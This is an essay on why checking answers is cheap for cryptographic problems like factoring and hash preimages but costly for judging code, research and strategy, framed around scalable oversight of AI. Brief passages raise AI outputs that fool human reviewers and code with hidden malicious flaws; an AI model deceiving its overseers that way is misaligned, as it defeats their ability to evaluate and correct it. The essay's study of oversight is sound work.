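# Cheap checking of cryptographic answers and costly checking of scientific, strategic and code-review judgments

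## What it means to check an answer, and why it matters for overseeing AI

Finding an answer and checking it can take very different amounts of work. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two by reading along the rows, columns and boxes. Computer scientists have had a precise question about this gap since 1971, and much of modern cryptography depends on the gap. It has recently become important to people who supervise AI systems. These systems now write software, draw conclusions from experiments and recommend courses of action, and somebody has to decide whether to accept the results. If checking were always easier than finding the answer, that person could leave the hard work to the machine.

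The word "checking" covers two activities. *Verification* means using a fixed procedure to establish whether an answer is correct, as with a Sudoku. *Evaluation*, or judging, means deciding how good an output is when no fixed procedure can settle it, as with a business plan. *Generation* means producing the answer, proof, program or plan. The *overseer* is the person or system that must approve or reject what an AI has produced.

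### The overseer's problem

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on alignment research, Leike (2023) described the problem with a graph. As AI progresses, it can handle harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. In the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly, so the training can be no better than the ratings. Leike expected this method to start failing roughly where AI passes the limit of what people can reliably evaluate.

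His example was a language model that writes an entire code base. A human reviewer will miss subtle bugs in it, as human reviewers already do. But if a second model identifies one line and an input on which that line fails, confirming the bug is much less work than finding it. Methods built on this idea are part of *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided.

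There is a second difficulty in testing whether such a method works, which Leike also raised. The test task should come from the real world and be too hard for people to evaluate without help, but somebody must know the correct answer to tell whether the help worked. Tasks that people cannot evaluate rarely come with a correct answer. One solution is for the experimenter to know something that the overseer does not.

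### Finding, knowing and checking

That arrangement involves three people or systems, and each raises a separate question: whether the solver can find the answer, whether the experimenter knows it, and whether the overseer can check it. The phrase "a hard problem with a known answer" means only that the experimenter knows the answer, but readers can easily assume that the overseer can check it too.

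| Task | Does the experimenter hold the answer? | Can an overseer without that answer check cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| A Sudoku whose setter began from a finished grid | Yes | Yes |
| Draw a network in which the shortest route between two points has ten links | Not necessarily | Yes |
| An expert-level science question from an exam with an answer key | Yes | No |
| Does a newly proposed diet improve the health of the general population? | No | No |

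The Sudoku has what cryptographers call a *planted solution*, meaning that the setter chose the solution first and built the puzzle around it. Knowing that solution is convenient, but a stranger can check a completed grid just as well without it. Checking an answer to the science question requires either the answer key or knowledge of the science.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference answer helps a grader. They had language models grade another model's answers to the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, and compared the grades with the true ones on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 when it had to judge the answers without a reference and 0.98 when it only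 had to check whether they matched one. A model about one four-hundredth its size scored 0.97 with the reference answers, far above the larger model without them. These questions have short final answers, which makes matching about as easy as it can be, but many AI benchmarks have the same format.

The network in the table is the reverse case. Countless drawings satisfy the request, so one stored answer doesn't help much in grading the others, but a simple program can measure the shortest route in any drawing.

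### NP and the checker V(x, w)

The theory of computation has an exact definition of a problem with a cheap check. Take a type of question with a yes-or-no answer, such as "can this partly filled Sudoku grid be completed?", and write x for one particular case of it. The problem belongs to the class *NP* if there is a program V, the *checker*, that takes x together with a second input w and behaves as follows:

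- if the true answer for x is yes, then there is at least one w, of length at most p(|x|), for which V(x, w) = 1;
- if the true answer is no, then V(x, w) = 0 for every w;
- V always finishes within q(|x|) steps.

|x| is the length of x in symbols, and p and q are polynomials, such as n² or n³ + 5n. The string w is the *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that lets the checker confirm the answer. For Sudoku, w is a completed grid. V confirms that w agrees with the printed clues and then reads 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes of nine cells each, which makes 243 cells to look at.

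The definition requires a certificate for every yes answer but not for a no. A completed grid proves that the grid can be completed, but someone who has established that no completion exists may have only a long record of failed attempts. Similarly, one input that crashes a program is a certificate that the program has a bug, but there is usually no comparably short proof that no input will crash it.

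The class *P* contains the problems that a program can solve without a certificate in a polynomial number of steps. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore w and solve the problem itself. *P versus NP* is the question of whether everything in NP is also in P, meaning that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no. The question was still open on 28 November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). Five days earlier, Anthropic and then OpenAI had released proofs of Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls it a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers have regarded as a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s.

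The answer to P versus NP would settle less about everyday tasks than people often suppose. The question is about how effort grows in the worst case as problems get larger, so it leaves open how hard any one puzzle is. A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that the specific problems today's encryption relies on are hard, and Basu and Sabin note that AI could still find shortcuts for those. A proof that P = NP might not provide a usable method, since a program that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin that if P = NP, almost all cryptography would be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

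The more basic limit is that the P versus NP question only covers problems that have a verifier V. Nobody has written a V for "is this merger a good idea?", so a proof either way would have no bearing on that question.

### Where the intuition comes from

A problem is in NP only if its solutions have a fast check. People who study P versus NP often come to feel that verification is easier than generation in general, but their examples, such as equations, passwords and puzzles, are all in NP. These examples support the narrower but still substantial claim that, where a fast check exists, checking takes no more computation than solving, and probably much less in some cases. They are not evidence about problems that nobody selected for having a fast check.

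Outside that selection, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide whether every program halts. The number of steps a program takes before halting is a certificate of a sort, since a checker could run the program for that many steps and see whether it stops. However, no formula that a computer could evaluate bounds that number in terms of the program's length, so an overseer who has watched a program run for a year cannot say whether it will stop tomorrow.

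Chandak and colleagues give a more general account of when checking becomes harder than generating. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can solve it can also check a proposed answer by comparing it with their own. Using a checker to find the answer, however, may mean trying exponentially many candidates. Generation gets easier as the number of correct answers grows. If A of the S possible strings are correct, someone who guesses at random and checks each guess needs about S/A attempts on average, which may be very few. The generator can choose a clearly correct answer, while the checker must also judge borderline ones. A large set of correct answers does not by itself make checking hard. There are many odd numbers, for example, but the last digit is enough to identify them. The difficulty of checking depends on how complicated the boundary between correct and incorrect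 answers is.

Cryptography has more cases in which an answer is harder to check than to produce, and Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, lists some as exceptions to the rule he defends. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but deciding whether a string of bits is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Writing one's own signature is also easier than telling whether a given squiggle is genuine. In the encryption case, the producer has the key, which would settle the matter, while the overseer has only the output.

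### Rejecting whatever cannot be checked

The natural reply to the halting example is that the overseer can demand the evidence if the producer has it. The overseer only has to judge the programs submitted, not every program that anyone could write, and can ask for another attempt when a program comes without an explanation short enough to follow. A program without loops or recursion obviously halts. If someone asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops when it finds one, they can refuse it.

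A procedure that accepts only work it can verify will reject some good work. Turing's theorem implies that any procedure that always reaches a verdict, and never accepts a program that runs forever, must reject some programs that halt. This is tolerable in ordinary programming, because a programmer who wants a program that halts can nearly always write one that plainly does. It is less tolerable when the valuable part of the work is the part nobody can follow. For example, a correct research result may rest on concepts its reviewers do not have.

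Leike's 2022 essay adopts the same policy for AI-written alignment research, which is to mistrust it and discard whatever people cannot rigorously evaluate. The essay also describes a case where following this policy takes a lot of work. If code may contain something malicious, the overseer cannot run it to see what happens, and rewriting the program from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. If the overseer does rewrite it, the AI has saved no work. We would need evidence to know how much good work a strict overseer would reject in practice, and the amount surely differs between a sorting routine and a theory of inflation.

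Refusal also protects only an overseer who can tell whether a submission has passed a real check. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier proposal for automating alignment research, objected that selecting for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. A dangerous submission would then look checkable but be wrong. Defenders of the policy answer that somebody else, possibly another AI, can point out the trick, and that a trick is easy to recognize once pointed out. This seems largely right for software, because a demonstration can usually settle a dispute over a vulnerability. But the lopsidedness of NP limits this defense, because a critic can prove that a flaw exists, while an overseer who has fixed every flaw that critics found still has no proof that none remain.

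### Leike's principle and Wei's five properties

Leike presents the principle that evaluation is easier than generation as a broad rule with exceptions. He supports it with formal problems in NP and with everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and companies assess employees in a fraction of the time the employees spend working. He also compares the more than 1,000 hours spent writing a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS with the roughly 12 hours spent reviewing it, and reports that two committees judging the same papers agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions.

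Apart from the formal problems, these examples call for judgment, and in several of them the judge has real-world results to go on, such as the final score of a match or a week's use of a phone. Someone judging a match plan before kick-off, or a phone from its blueprints, would have no such results. Leike leaves open how much easier evaluation is than generation when there is no real-world feedback, and he cites nutritional supplements as a market full of poor products because buyers have no laboratory to test them in. The conference figure also needs careful reading, because committees that reject most papers would agree more than half the time if they decided at random, and two committees can agree and both be wrong.

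Some direct evidence from language models is less favorable to the principle. Chandak and colleagues compared how often models of various sizes could produce the right answer to a benchmark question with how often they could recognize it, judging each candidate answer separately and without a key. The two rates were close, and the smaller models were worse at recognizing. The test was strict, because a model got credit only if it accepted the right candidate and rejected every wrong one. Even so, the results show no sign that judging answers has a large general advantage over producing them.

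Where Leike looks for a general rule, the AI researcher Jason Wei asks which tasks have the advantage. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
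5. Solutions can be ranked by how good they are, as well as sorted into right and wrong.

Sudoku has the first four of these properties. A new diet has hardly any, because a proposal such as "eat only bison and broccoli" takes seconds to make and years to test. Wei also describes intermediate tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. He points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and good test cases make a programming exercise much easier to check. Someone has to do that preparation first, and an answer key helps only the people who have it.

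Wei's *verifier's law* holds that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The reasoning is that a fast, accurate check can score millions of attempts, and the AI can learn from each score. AI's recent results in mathematics, where people agree on what counts as a proof, fit the law well. They are weaker evidence about less verifiable tasks, because those tasks are seldom measured. Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have his first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. *Benchmarking real work*, a proposal for collecting test tasks from software engineers' daily work, likewise argues that HCAST, a benchmark of long tasks, contains too few that are hard to evaluate and so may overstate what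 AI can do. The selection that shaped people's intuitions about NP has also shaped how AI is measured.

### Hardness ladders, crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

A *hardness ladder* is a test that takes full advantage of answers being easy to check. It is a series of problems of one kind whose difficulty the experimenter raises with a single setting, such as the number of digits in a number to be factored. Sudoku provides a small example, because the rules for the usual 9 by 9 grid also work for 16 by 16 and 25 by 25. Checking the largest grid takes 1,875 cell readings instead of 243, which is still trivial for a computer, while the number of ways to fill the blanks grows far faster.

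Ladders are useful for studying *easy-to-hard generalization*, which is performance on hard problems after training only on easy ones. An experimenter can train a model on small grids, test it on large ones and score every attempt exactly. This matters for oversight because, if people can supervise only easy tasks, they will want to know how a model trained on those tasks will perform on harder ones. A related approach, *weak-to-strong generalization*, trains a stronger model on labels from a weaker supervisor in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor.

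The tasks that worry overseers differ from Sudoku in kind as well as in size. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from Leike. *Crisp tasks*, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, so success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. *Fuzzy tasks* lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. People recognize a picture of a bus without trouble, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The difficult tasks are what the paper calls *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear criteria and "for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Deciding what a body of experiments implies is often such a task. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, though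 the evidence for it was lacking.

For tasks of this sort, the top rungs of the ladder experiment can't be measured. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, we can't directly measure how well training has generalized to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on it. They see two remedies, either understanding generalization well enough to predict it or getting better at evaluating.

Ansh, in a post on combining scalable oversight with weak-to-strong methods, is more hopeful about transfer. He separates generalization across difficulty from generalization across subject, because the tasks people can evaluate well need not be easier than the ones they can't. For example, designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as making advanced AI safe, and people may be better at judging protocols only because more work has gone into cryptography. He would therefore train AI on hard subjects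 with good supervision and hope that the skill carries over to neighboring subjects with poor supervision. He presents this as an intuition, and he expects transfer from cryptography to another branch of computer science to be much easier than transfer to population ethics.

That hope is the main objection to the argument below. If skill at checkable problems carries over to the others, the conclusion will matter little even if all the premises are true.

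1. A hardness ladder measures the difficulty of production. What grows from one rung to the next is the work of finding an answer.
2. The check stays cheap on every rung, so the experimenter can score the hardest problems as reliably as the easiest.
3. Overseeing code, research and strategy is hard because the checks are costly or missing, and the overseer has to judge.
4. Therefore results on hardness ladders, including good performance on high rungs after training on low ones, may not carry over to oversight.

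## Factoring and hash preimages: answers anyone can check

The number 8051 is the product of two primes. The simplest way to find them is trial division, dividing 8051 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime until one goes in exactly. The smaller factor cannot exceed the square root of 8051, which is just under 90. The search takes 23 divisions, ending at 83, and the other factor is 97. Someone who is given both factors can confirm them with one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8051.

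As numbers get longer, the work of trial division grows much faster than the work of multiplication. Doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work of multiplying by the school method, but it squares the range that trial division has to cover. For a 100-digit number, that range runs up to 10⁵⁰, so nobody factors such numbers this way.

### How the number field sieve works

Better methods start from the school algebra identity x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y). For example, 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. Few numbers factor this easily, but the methods only need two squares whose difference is a *multiple* of the number N. If N divides (x − y)(x + y), then N often shares a factor with each bracket, and Euclid's algorithm for common divisors finds it quickly.

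Such squares can be built by multiplying smaller numbers. Take N = 1649. Neither 41² − 1649 = 32 nor 43² − 1649 = 200 is a square, but their product is 6400 = 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² differ by a multiple of 1649. Since 41 × 43 = 1763, that difference is (1763 − 80)(1763 + 80) = 1683 × 1843. 1649 and 1683 share the factor 17, which gives 1649 = 17 × 97.

The trick worked because 32 and 200 factor into very small primes (2⁵ and 2³ × 5²), so it was easy to see that together they contain each prime an even number of times. For a large N, a program has to collect a huge number of values that factor this way, a step called sieving. It then solves a huge system of equations, the matrix step, to find a set of these values whose product is a square. The *quadratic sieve* does this much as in the example. Heinrichs and Januszewski's *cuda-mpqs* (2026) describes a version for graphics processors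 (GPUs) that factored a 512-bit number in July 2026.

The trouble is that values made only of small primes become rarer as the values grow. The *number field sieve*, the best known method for numbers of more than about 100 digits, does part of the arithmetic in a number system that includes a root of a chosen polynomial. This makes the values that have to break down much smaller. Its work grows roughly as

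exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

leaving out a correction that matters less and less as N grows. In the same notation, trial division takes up to exp(½ ln N) steps. For an 896-bit number the sieve formula gives about 2⁸², against 2⁴⁴⁸ for trial division. Two more bits are enough to double the range of trial division. Around 900 bits, doubling the work of the number field sieve takes about 26 more bits, or eight decimal digits.

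The formula is a heuristic estimate for one method, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾*, gives a computer-checked proof that a program that makes no random choices can factor N in a number of steps that grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. The previous best proven bound was about N^(1/5). The number field sieve already appears to do better than the new bound guarantees, so the proof does not by itself make any particular key easier to factor. Practical costs do fall, though, and in November Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that agents working with cryptographers had found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, which are now obsolete.

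### The record numbers

The best-known series of factoring challenges comes from RSA Laboratories, which in 1991 published a list of products of two primes and offered cash prizes for factoring some of them. An RSA public key contains such a product, and anyone who can factor it can read messages encrypted with that key. Cook's *New RSA number factored* warns that the challenge numbers have confusing names because some are based on length in decimal digits and others on length in bits. RSA-260, which has 260 digits, is larger than RSA-768, which has 768 bits.

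A home computer can now factor the smaller RSA numbers. In *RSA_numbers*, Stamm-Wilbrandt ran one program on one desktop processor and factored a 59-digit number in 1 second, a 79-digit number in 70 seconds, a 100-digit number in an hour and a half, and a 110-digit number in almost 14 hours.

RSA-250 held the factoring record from February 2020. According to the announcement, reproduced in Schneier (2020), *RSA-250 Factored*, the computation took roughly 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. Sieving took 2,450 of these and the matrix step 250. Thomé (2024), a member of the team, gives a slightly higher total of 2,900 core-years in the talk *Large-scale computations for PKC*.

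Two new records followed in September 2026. On the 3rd, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260. He estimated that the computation took 13.5 GPU-years, which would cost about $400,000 at market prices. On the 19th, Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with Anthropic's model Claude, according to his *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, and that Claude's part was to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. On 1 December, the record-tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed RSA-896 as the largest RSA number factored. Lu had factored RSA-270 in November, but that number is one bit shorter than RSA-896, though both have 270 digits.

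| Number | Size in bits | Cost of the search | Machine multiplications to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8051 | 13 | 23 divisions | 1 |
| RSA-100 | 330 | 1.5 hours on one desktop | 9 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | about 2,700 core-years | 49 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | about 13.5 GPU-years | 49 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | about 30 GPU-years | 49 |

The last column assumes a processor that multiplies 64-bit numbers. Each factor of RSA-896 has 135 digits and fits into seven 64-bit blocks, so long multiplication takes 7 × 7 = 49 block multiplications and some additions. A laptop can do this in well under a microsecond. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The two factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

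Core-years and GPU-years are different units, so the table does not show that RSA-260 took less work than RSA-250. The formula gives about 2.6 times as much work for RSA-260, close to the "roughly three times" that Thomé told Scientific American. *Is RSA broken?* applies the same formula to a 2048-bit number, the size of an ordinary key today, and gets about 35 billion times the work of RSA-896. Checking its factors would take 256 block multiplications, compared with 49 for RSA-896.

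### Planting a solution

An experimenter can create a factoring problem with a known answer by choosing the primes first. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* describes generating two 1000-digit primes and multiplying them. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but the person who chose them knows them. This is called a planted solution, and it works at any size, so there is no limit to how hard the problems can be made. The two primes are also a *trapdoor*, secret information that makes an otherwise hard problem easy for whoever holds it. The owner of an RSA key uses such primes to decrypt messages.

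The method depends on being able to recognize a prime without trying to factor it. If p is prime and does not divide a, then dividing a^(p−1) by p leaves remainder 1. Dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8051 leaves 2274, so 8051 is not prime. The calculation takes only 12 squarings and a few doublings, and the computer keeps the numbers small by taking the remainder after each step. It does not reveal the factors, 83 and 97. A few composite numbers pass this test for nearly every a, so programs use a stricter version, the Miller–Rabin test, which a composite number passes with probability at most 1/4 for each randomly chosen a. The chance that a composite number passes 40 rounds is below one in 10²⁴. About one in 1,150 odd 1000-digit numbers is prime, so a laptop can find one in seconds by testing random candidates.

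Anyone who wants certainty can ask for a certificate of primality. Cook mentions Pratt certificates, which can be illustrated with 83. The prime factors of 82 are 2 and 41. When divided by 83, 2⁸² leaves a remainder of 1, but 2⁴¹ leaves 82 and 2² leaves 4. Only a prime allows this pattern, so once 2 and 41 are known to be prime, 83 is too. Producing a Pratt certificate for a prime p requires factoring p − 1, which can be hard. For large primes, people generally use certificates based on elliptic curves instead.

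The number of digits is a fair measure of a planted problem's difficulty only if the experimenter picks the primes at random and independently. We could easily write 8051 as a difference of two squares because its factors, 83 and 97, are close together. The same method would almost immediately factor the product of two 1000-digit primes that lie very close together, even though the product looks very hard to factor. *Is RSA broken?* makes a game of such flaws by inviting AI agents to crack eight deliberately flawed keys of 1024 to 2048 bits, all longer than the record.

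Anyone can check an answer without having the solution used to create the problem, as with a Sudoku. RSA Laboratories reported that it had destroyed the hard drive of the computer that generated its challenge numbers, so that no record of the primes would exist.

### Hash preimages

A *hash function* is a fixed procedure that turns any piece of data into a string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The output for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the output for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A small change in the input scrambles the whole output, so the output of a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close the guess was. A *preimage* of an output is any input that produces it.

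If a hash has n bits and each new input is equally likely to produce any of the 2ⁿ outputs, each guess succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, and a solver needs 2ⁿ guesses on average. For SHA-256, that is about 10⁷⁷ guesses. Checking a proposed preimage requires running the function once and comparing the output with the target hash.

The 2ⁿ figure is exact for an idealized hash function that a solver can run but whose internal operations it can't examine. A real hash function is a published list of operations, and no proof rules out that someone could find a shortcut through them. Rousseau's factoring proof uses a technique from the October 2026 refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic problem in NP takes exponential time. Those refutations, like an answer to P versus NP, don't settle how hard any particular hash function is to attack.

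Planting is even easier here than with factoring, since the experimenter only has to pick a secret, hash it and publish the result. There are two ways to build a ladder:

- **Shorten the hash.** The solver has to match only the first n bits of the output, so each extra bit doubles the work. At ten million guesses a second, 20 bits take a tenth of a second on average, 40 bits take about 30 hours and 60 bits take more than 3,600 years.
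- **Shrink the space of secrets.** The hash keeps its full length, but the experimenter announces that the secret is, say, a four-digit PIN. The solver then needs about 5,000 guesses on average, and each extra digit multiplies the work by ten.

The two kinds of ladder differ in how useful the known answer is. With a 20-bit hash, about one input in a million matches, so the solver will probably return a correct input other than the one the experimenter planted. A grader who compared the two would wrongly reject it. With a full-length hash and a four-digit PIN, the matching PIN is almost certainly the planted one. Factoring avoids the problem of multiple correct answers because a number has only one set of prime factors.

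### What these checks have in common

Lu announced his result by posting a 130-digit number on X, followed by the words "divides RSA-260". According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, he said little about his method except that he had used "good old paper and pencil". The magazine supposed that he had tried primes at random, which could not have worked because there are more than 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits. *Is RSA broken?* credits an AI-assisted adaptation of the number field sieve for GPUs. Anyone with suitable software could check the answer by doing the division, without knowing how Lu had found it.

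So the checker does not have to trust the solver or know who the solver is, because the question is fixed before the search starts and the criterion is complete. All that matters is whether two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to N. Matching the last three digits of RSA-896 is not a complete criterion, because it is easy to find other pairs of numbers whose product ends in 391. A solver also gains nothing by arguing persuasively for a wrong answer such as 83 × 91, because the product is still 7553.

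A badly written checker can still accept an invalid answer. If its author forgets to exclude 1 as a factor, it will accept 8051 = 1 × 8051. But the whole rule for checking a factorization fits on one line, so a reader can see that the fix is complete.

The check shows only that the answer is correct. It does not show whether the solver used a new algorithm or a stolen key, or whether the solver should have been attacking that key.

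### Hashmarks and the need for a fixed string

*Hashmarks* are a proposed way to test AI on dangerous knowledge, meant to extend this kind of check to questions about the world. An ordinary benchmark on bioterrorism would need an answer key, and publishing the key would spread the knowledge. In a hashmark, experts write questions and hash their answers, and an auditor publishes the questions with only the hashes. A developer can then hash a model's answer and see whether it matches the published hash.

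Before publication, the experts also answer each other's questions without seeing the original answers. Without learning any of the answers, the auditor compares the hashes and discards questions that too few experts answered or on which they disagreed.

The scheme works only for answers that are a fixed string, because a one-character difference between the stored answer and the model's answer produces completely different hashes. The proposal's suggested answers therefore include the standard name of a chemical and its structure in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as lines of text. Even SMILES needs an extra rule, because CCO and OCC are both valid ways to write ethanol but have different hashes. For a question such as "what is the weakest point in this plan?", two experts could give the same answer in different words, and the auditor would record a disagreement.

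The answer must also be hard to guess, because anyone can find the answer to a yes-or-no question by hashing both options. The proposal slows guessing with a deliberately slow hash, set so that one processor core can make about one guess a minute. At that rate, trying a list of 1,000 plausible chemicals would take about 17 hours. A language model could shorten the search by putting the most likely candidates first.

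A match in a hashmark is weaker evidence of a correct answer than a match in a preimage problem, where any input with the right hash is correct by definition. The hashmark match shows only that the model gave the same string as the experts, so if the experts share a mistake, a model that answers correctly will fail.

### What a rung measures

Each rung of the factoring ladder measures how much computation it takes to find the factors with the available software and hardware, so the amount changes over time. Thomé lists about 1,500 core-years for RSA-768 in 2009 and about 1,000 for RSA-240 in 2019, although RSA-240 is 27 bits longer. RSA-100 took a few days on a $500,000 machine in 1991, and Cook, in *Factoring RSA100*, reports factoring it in about 23 minutes. The hash ladder is narrower because, as long as no shortcut is known, a higher rung requires more guesses but no more insight.

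Neither ladder tests an overseer's judgment, but evaluating the software produced in the RSA-896 run would require it. The correct product confirms that Claude's adapted program factored one number. The product would still have been correct if the new code had missed a tenth of the useful values during sieving, wasted half of the GPUs' time or contained a bug that appears only with longer inputs. To find such faults, somebody would have to test the program on other inputs and read the code.

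## Three cryptographic results from 2026 and what each cost to check

Some results in cryptography take far longer to check than a factorization. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic published three results that its Claude models had found. One explains where the constants in a widely used signature standard came from. The other two are attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of the cipher AES.

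| Result | Claude's time to find it | What a checker does | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the NIST curve seeds | Under half an hour | Regenerates the published seeds | Under two days, including writing the program |
| Attack on HAWK | About 60 hours, including Claude's own checks | Runs the attack and tests the recovered key | A few hours |
| Attack on 7-round AES | About a week | Studies the argument and the count of steps | Nearly a month for two researchers |

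### The NIST seeds and the lost passphrase

A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. ECDSA, a signature standard used across the web, relies on elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b. The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. Cook (2026) explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that, as far as anyone knows, nearly every value of b gives a secure curve, but somebody could in principle pick a b that makes the curve weak.

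The standard derives each b by hashing a 160-bit *seed* with SHA-1. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and NIST adopted the curves in 2000. A designer can't choose a weak b first and work back to a seed, since that would mean finding a hash preimage. But a designer who knew of a secret class of weak curves could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. People had some reason to suspect this, because the NSA had put a backdoor into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

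Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who generated the seeds, remembered hashing a joke sentence, something like "Jerry deserves a raise." The exact wording was lost with his old computer, and none of the similar phrases he tried later produced a match. Solinas died in early 2023. That October the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty of $12,288 for the inputs behind five of the seeds, tripled if the winner gave it to charity. His terms, set out in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, placed almost no limits on how people could find the answer. They could guess, compute or track down former NSA staff, because one run of SHA-1 would confirm a correct phrase. Valsorda warned that finding a phrase would not fully prove that the NSA had chosen the seeds innocently, because someone looking for a weak curve could have tried many phrases.

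*Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the passphrase story, and that Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. According to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used one of the ordinary random number generators that came with the C programming language in the 1990s. Such a generator repeats the same simple arithmetic from a starting number, so its output has patterns. In some of the seeds, every 32-bit block began with a zero, which would happen by chance about once in 5,810 times but is normal for a generator called lrand48. Claude then ran the arithmetic backwards from the seeds of the ten curves of the type ECDSA mostly uses and found that the starting numbers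 were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the answer by writing his own version of the generator. To reproduce the seed of the curve P-256, the program starts from 871696354, the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. It draws 20 bytes at a time, and the 1,842nd draw is the published 160-bit seed. The first 8,192 draws from every starting second in 1997 and 1998 total about 2³⁹, so the probability that an unrelated 160-bit string would match one of them by chance is about 1 in 2¹²¹.

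The bounty had asked for a phrase, and the solution did not contain one, so a program that hashed each submission and compared the result with the seeds would have rejected it. Valsorda had to decide for himself that a clock time and a position answered the question as well as a sentence would have, though the decision was easy.

### From the regenerated seeds to the missing backdoor

Most draws do not give a usable curve, so the NSA's program had to test each one and reject the failures. Those tests were state-of-the-art computations in 1997 and now take minutes. When Valsorda repeated them, he found 21 usable draws, of which only 10 had become published seeds. In the P-256 run, the 876th draw would have worked, but the NSA used the 1,842nd. He found no good explanation for the skipped draws. He considered a bug in the NSA's software that wrongly rejected half of the good curves. He also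 considered that the tests might have taken numbers from the same generator and so used up some of the draws, but the gaps were too irregular to fit this explanation well.

The skipped draws matter because someone searching for a weak curve would also skip usable ones. Valsorda estimated that such a person could have chosen from about 2³⁰, or a billion, seeds for each curve. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, each a possible starting time, and allowing any of the first 16 usable draws for each starting time multiplies this by 2⁴. A search that small would probably succeed only if at least one curve in a billion had the secret weakness. The most detailed earlier proposal for how the NSA could have picked weak curves, by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, used 70 bits of freedom, compared with about 30 here, and Valsorda concludes that the discovery rules that technique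 out.

The case against a backdoor therefore also depends on believing that the NSA did not know of a weakness common enough to turn up in a billion tries yet still unknown to everyone else after 25 years. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that such a secret was implausible, and most specialists already agreed. Their argument is good, but running the generator does not test it. Owen reports that Anthropic reasons similarly about the skipped draws, arguing that there were too few for a deliberate selection of weak curves to be plausible. Anthropic therefore describes a backdoor as much less plausible than before. Cook goes further and writes that the researchers showed the curves were not seeded with a backdoor, but the check anyone can run shows only that a 1990s random number generator, started from certain clock times, produces the seeds.

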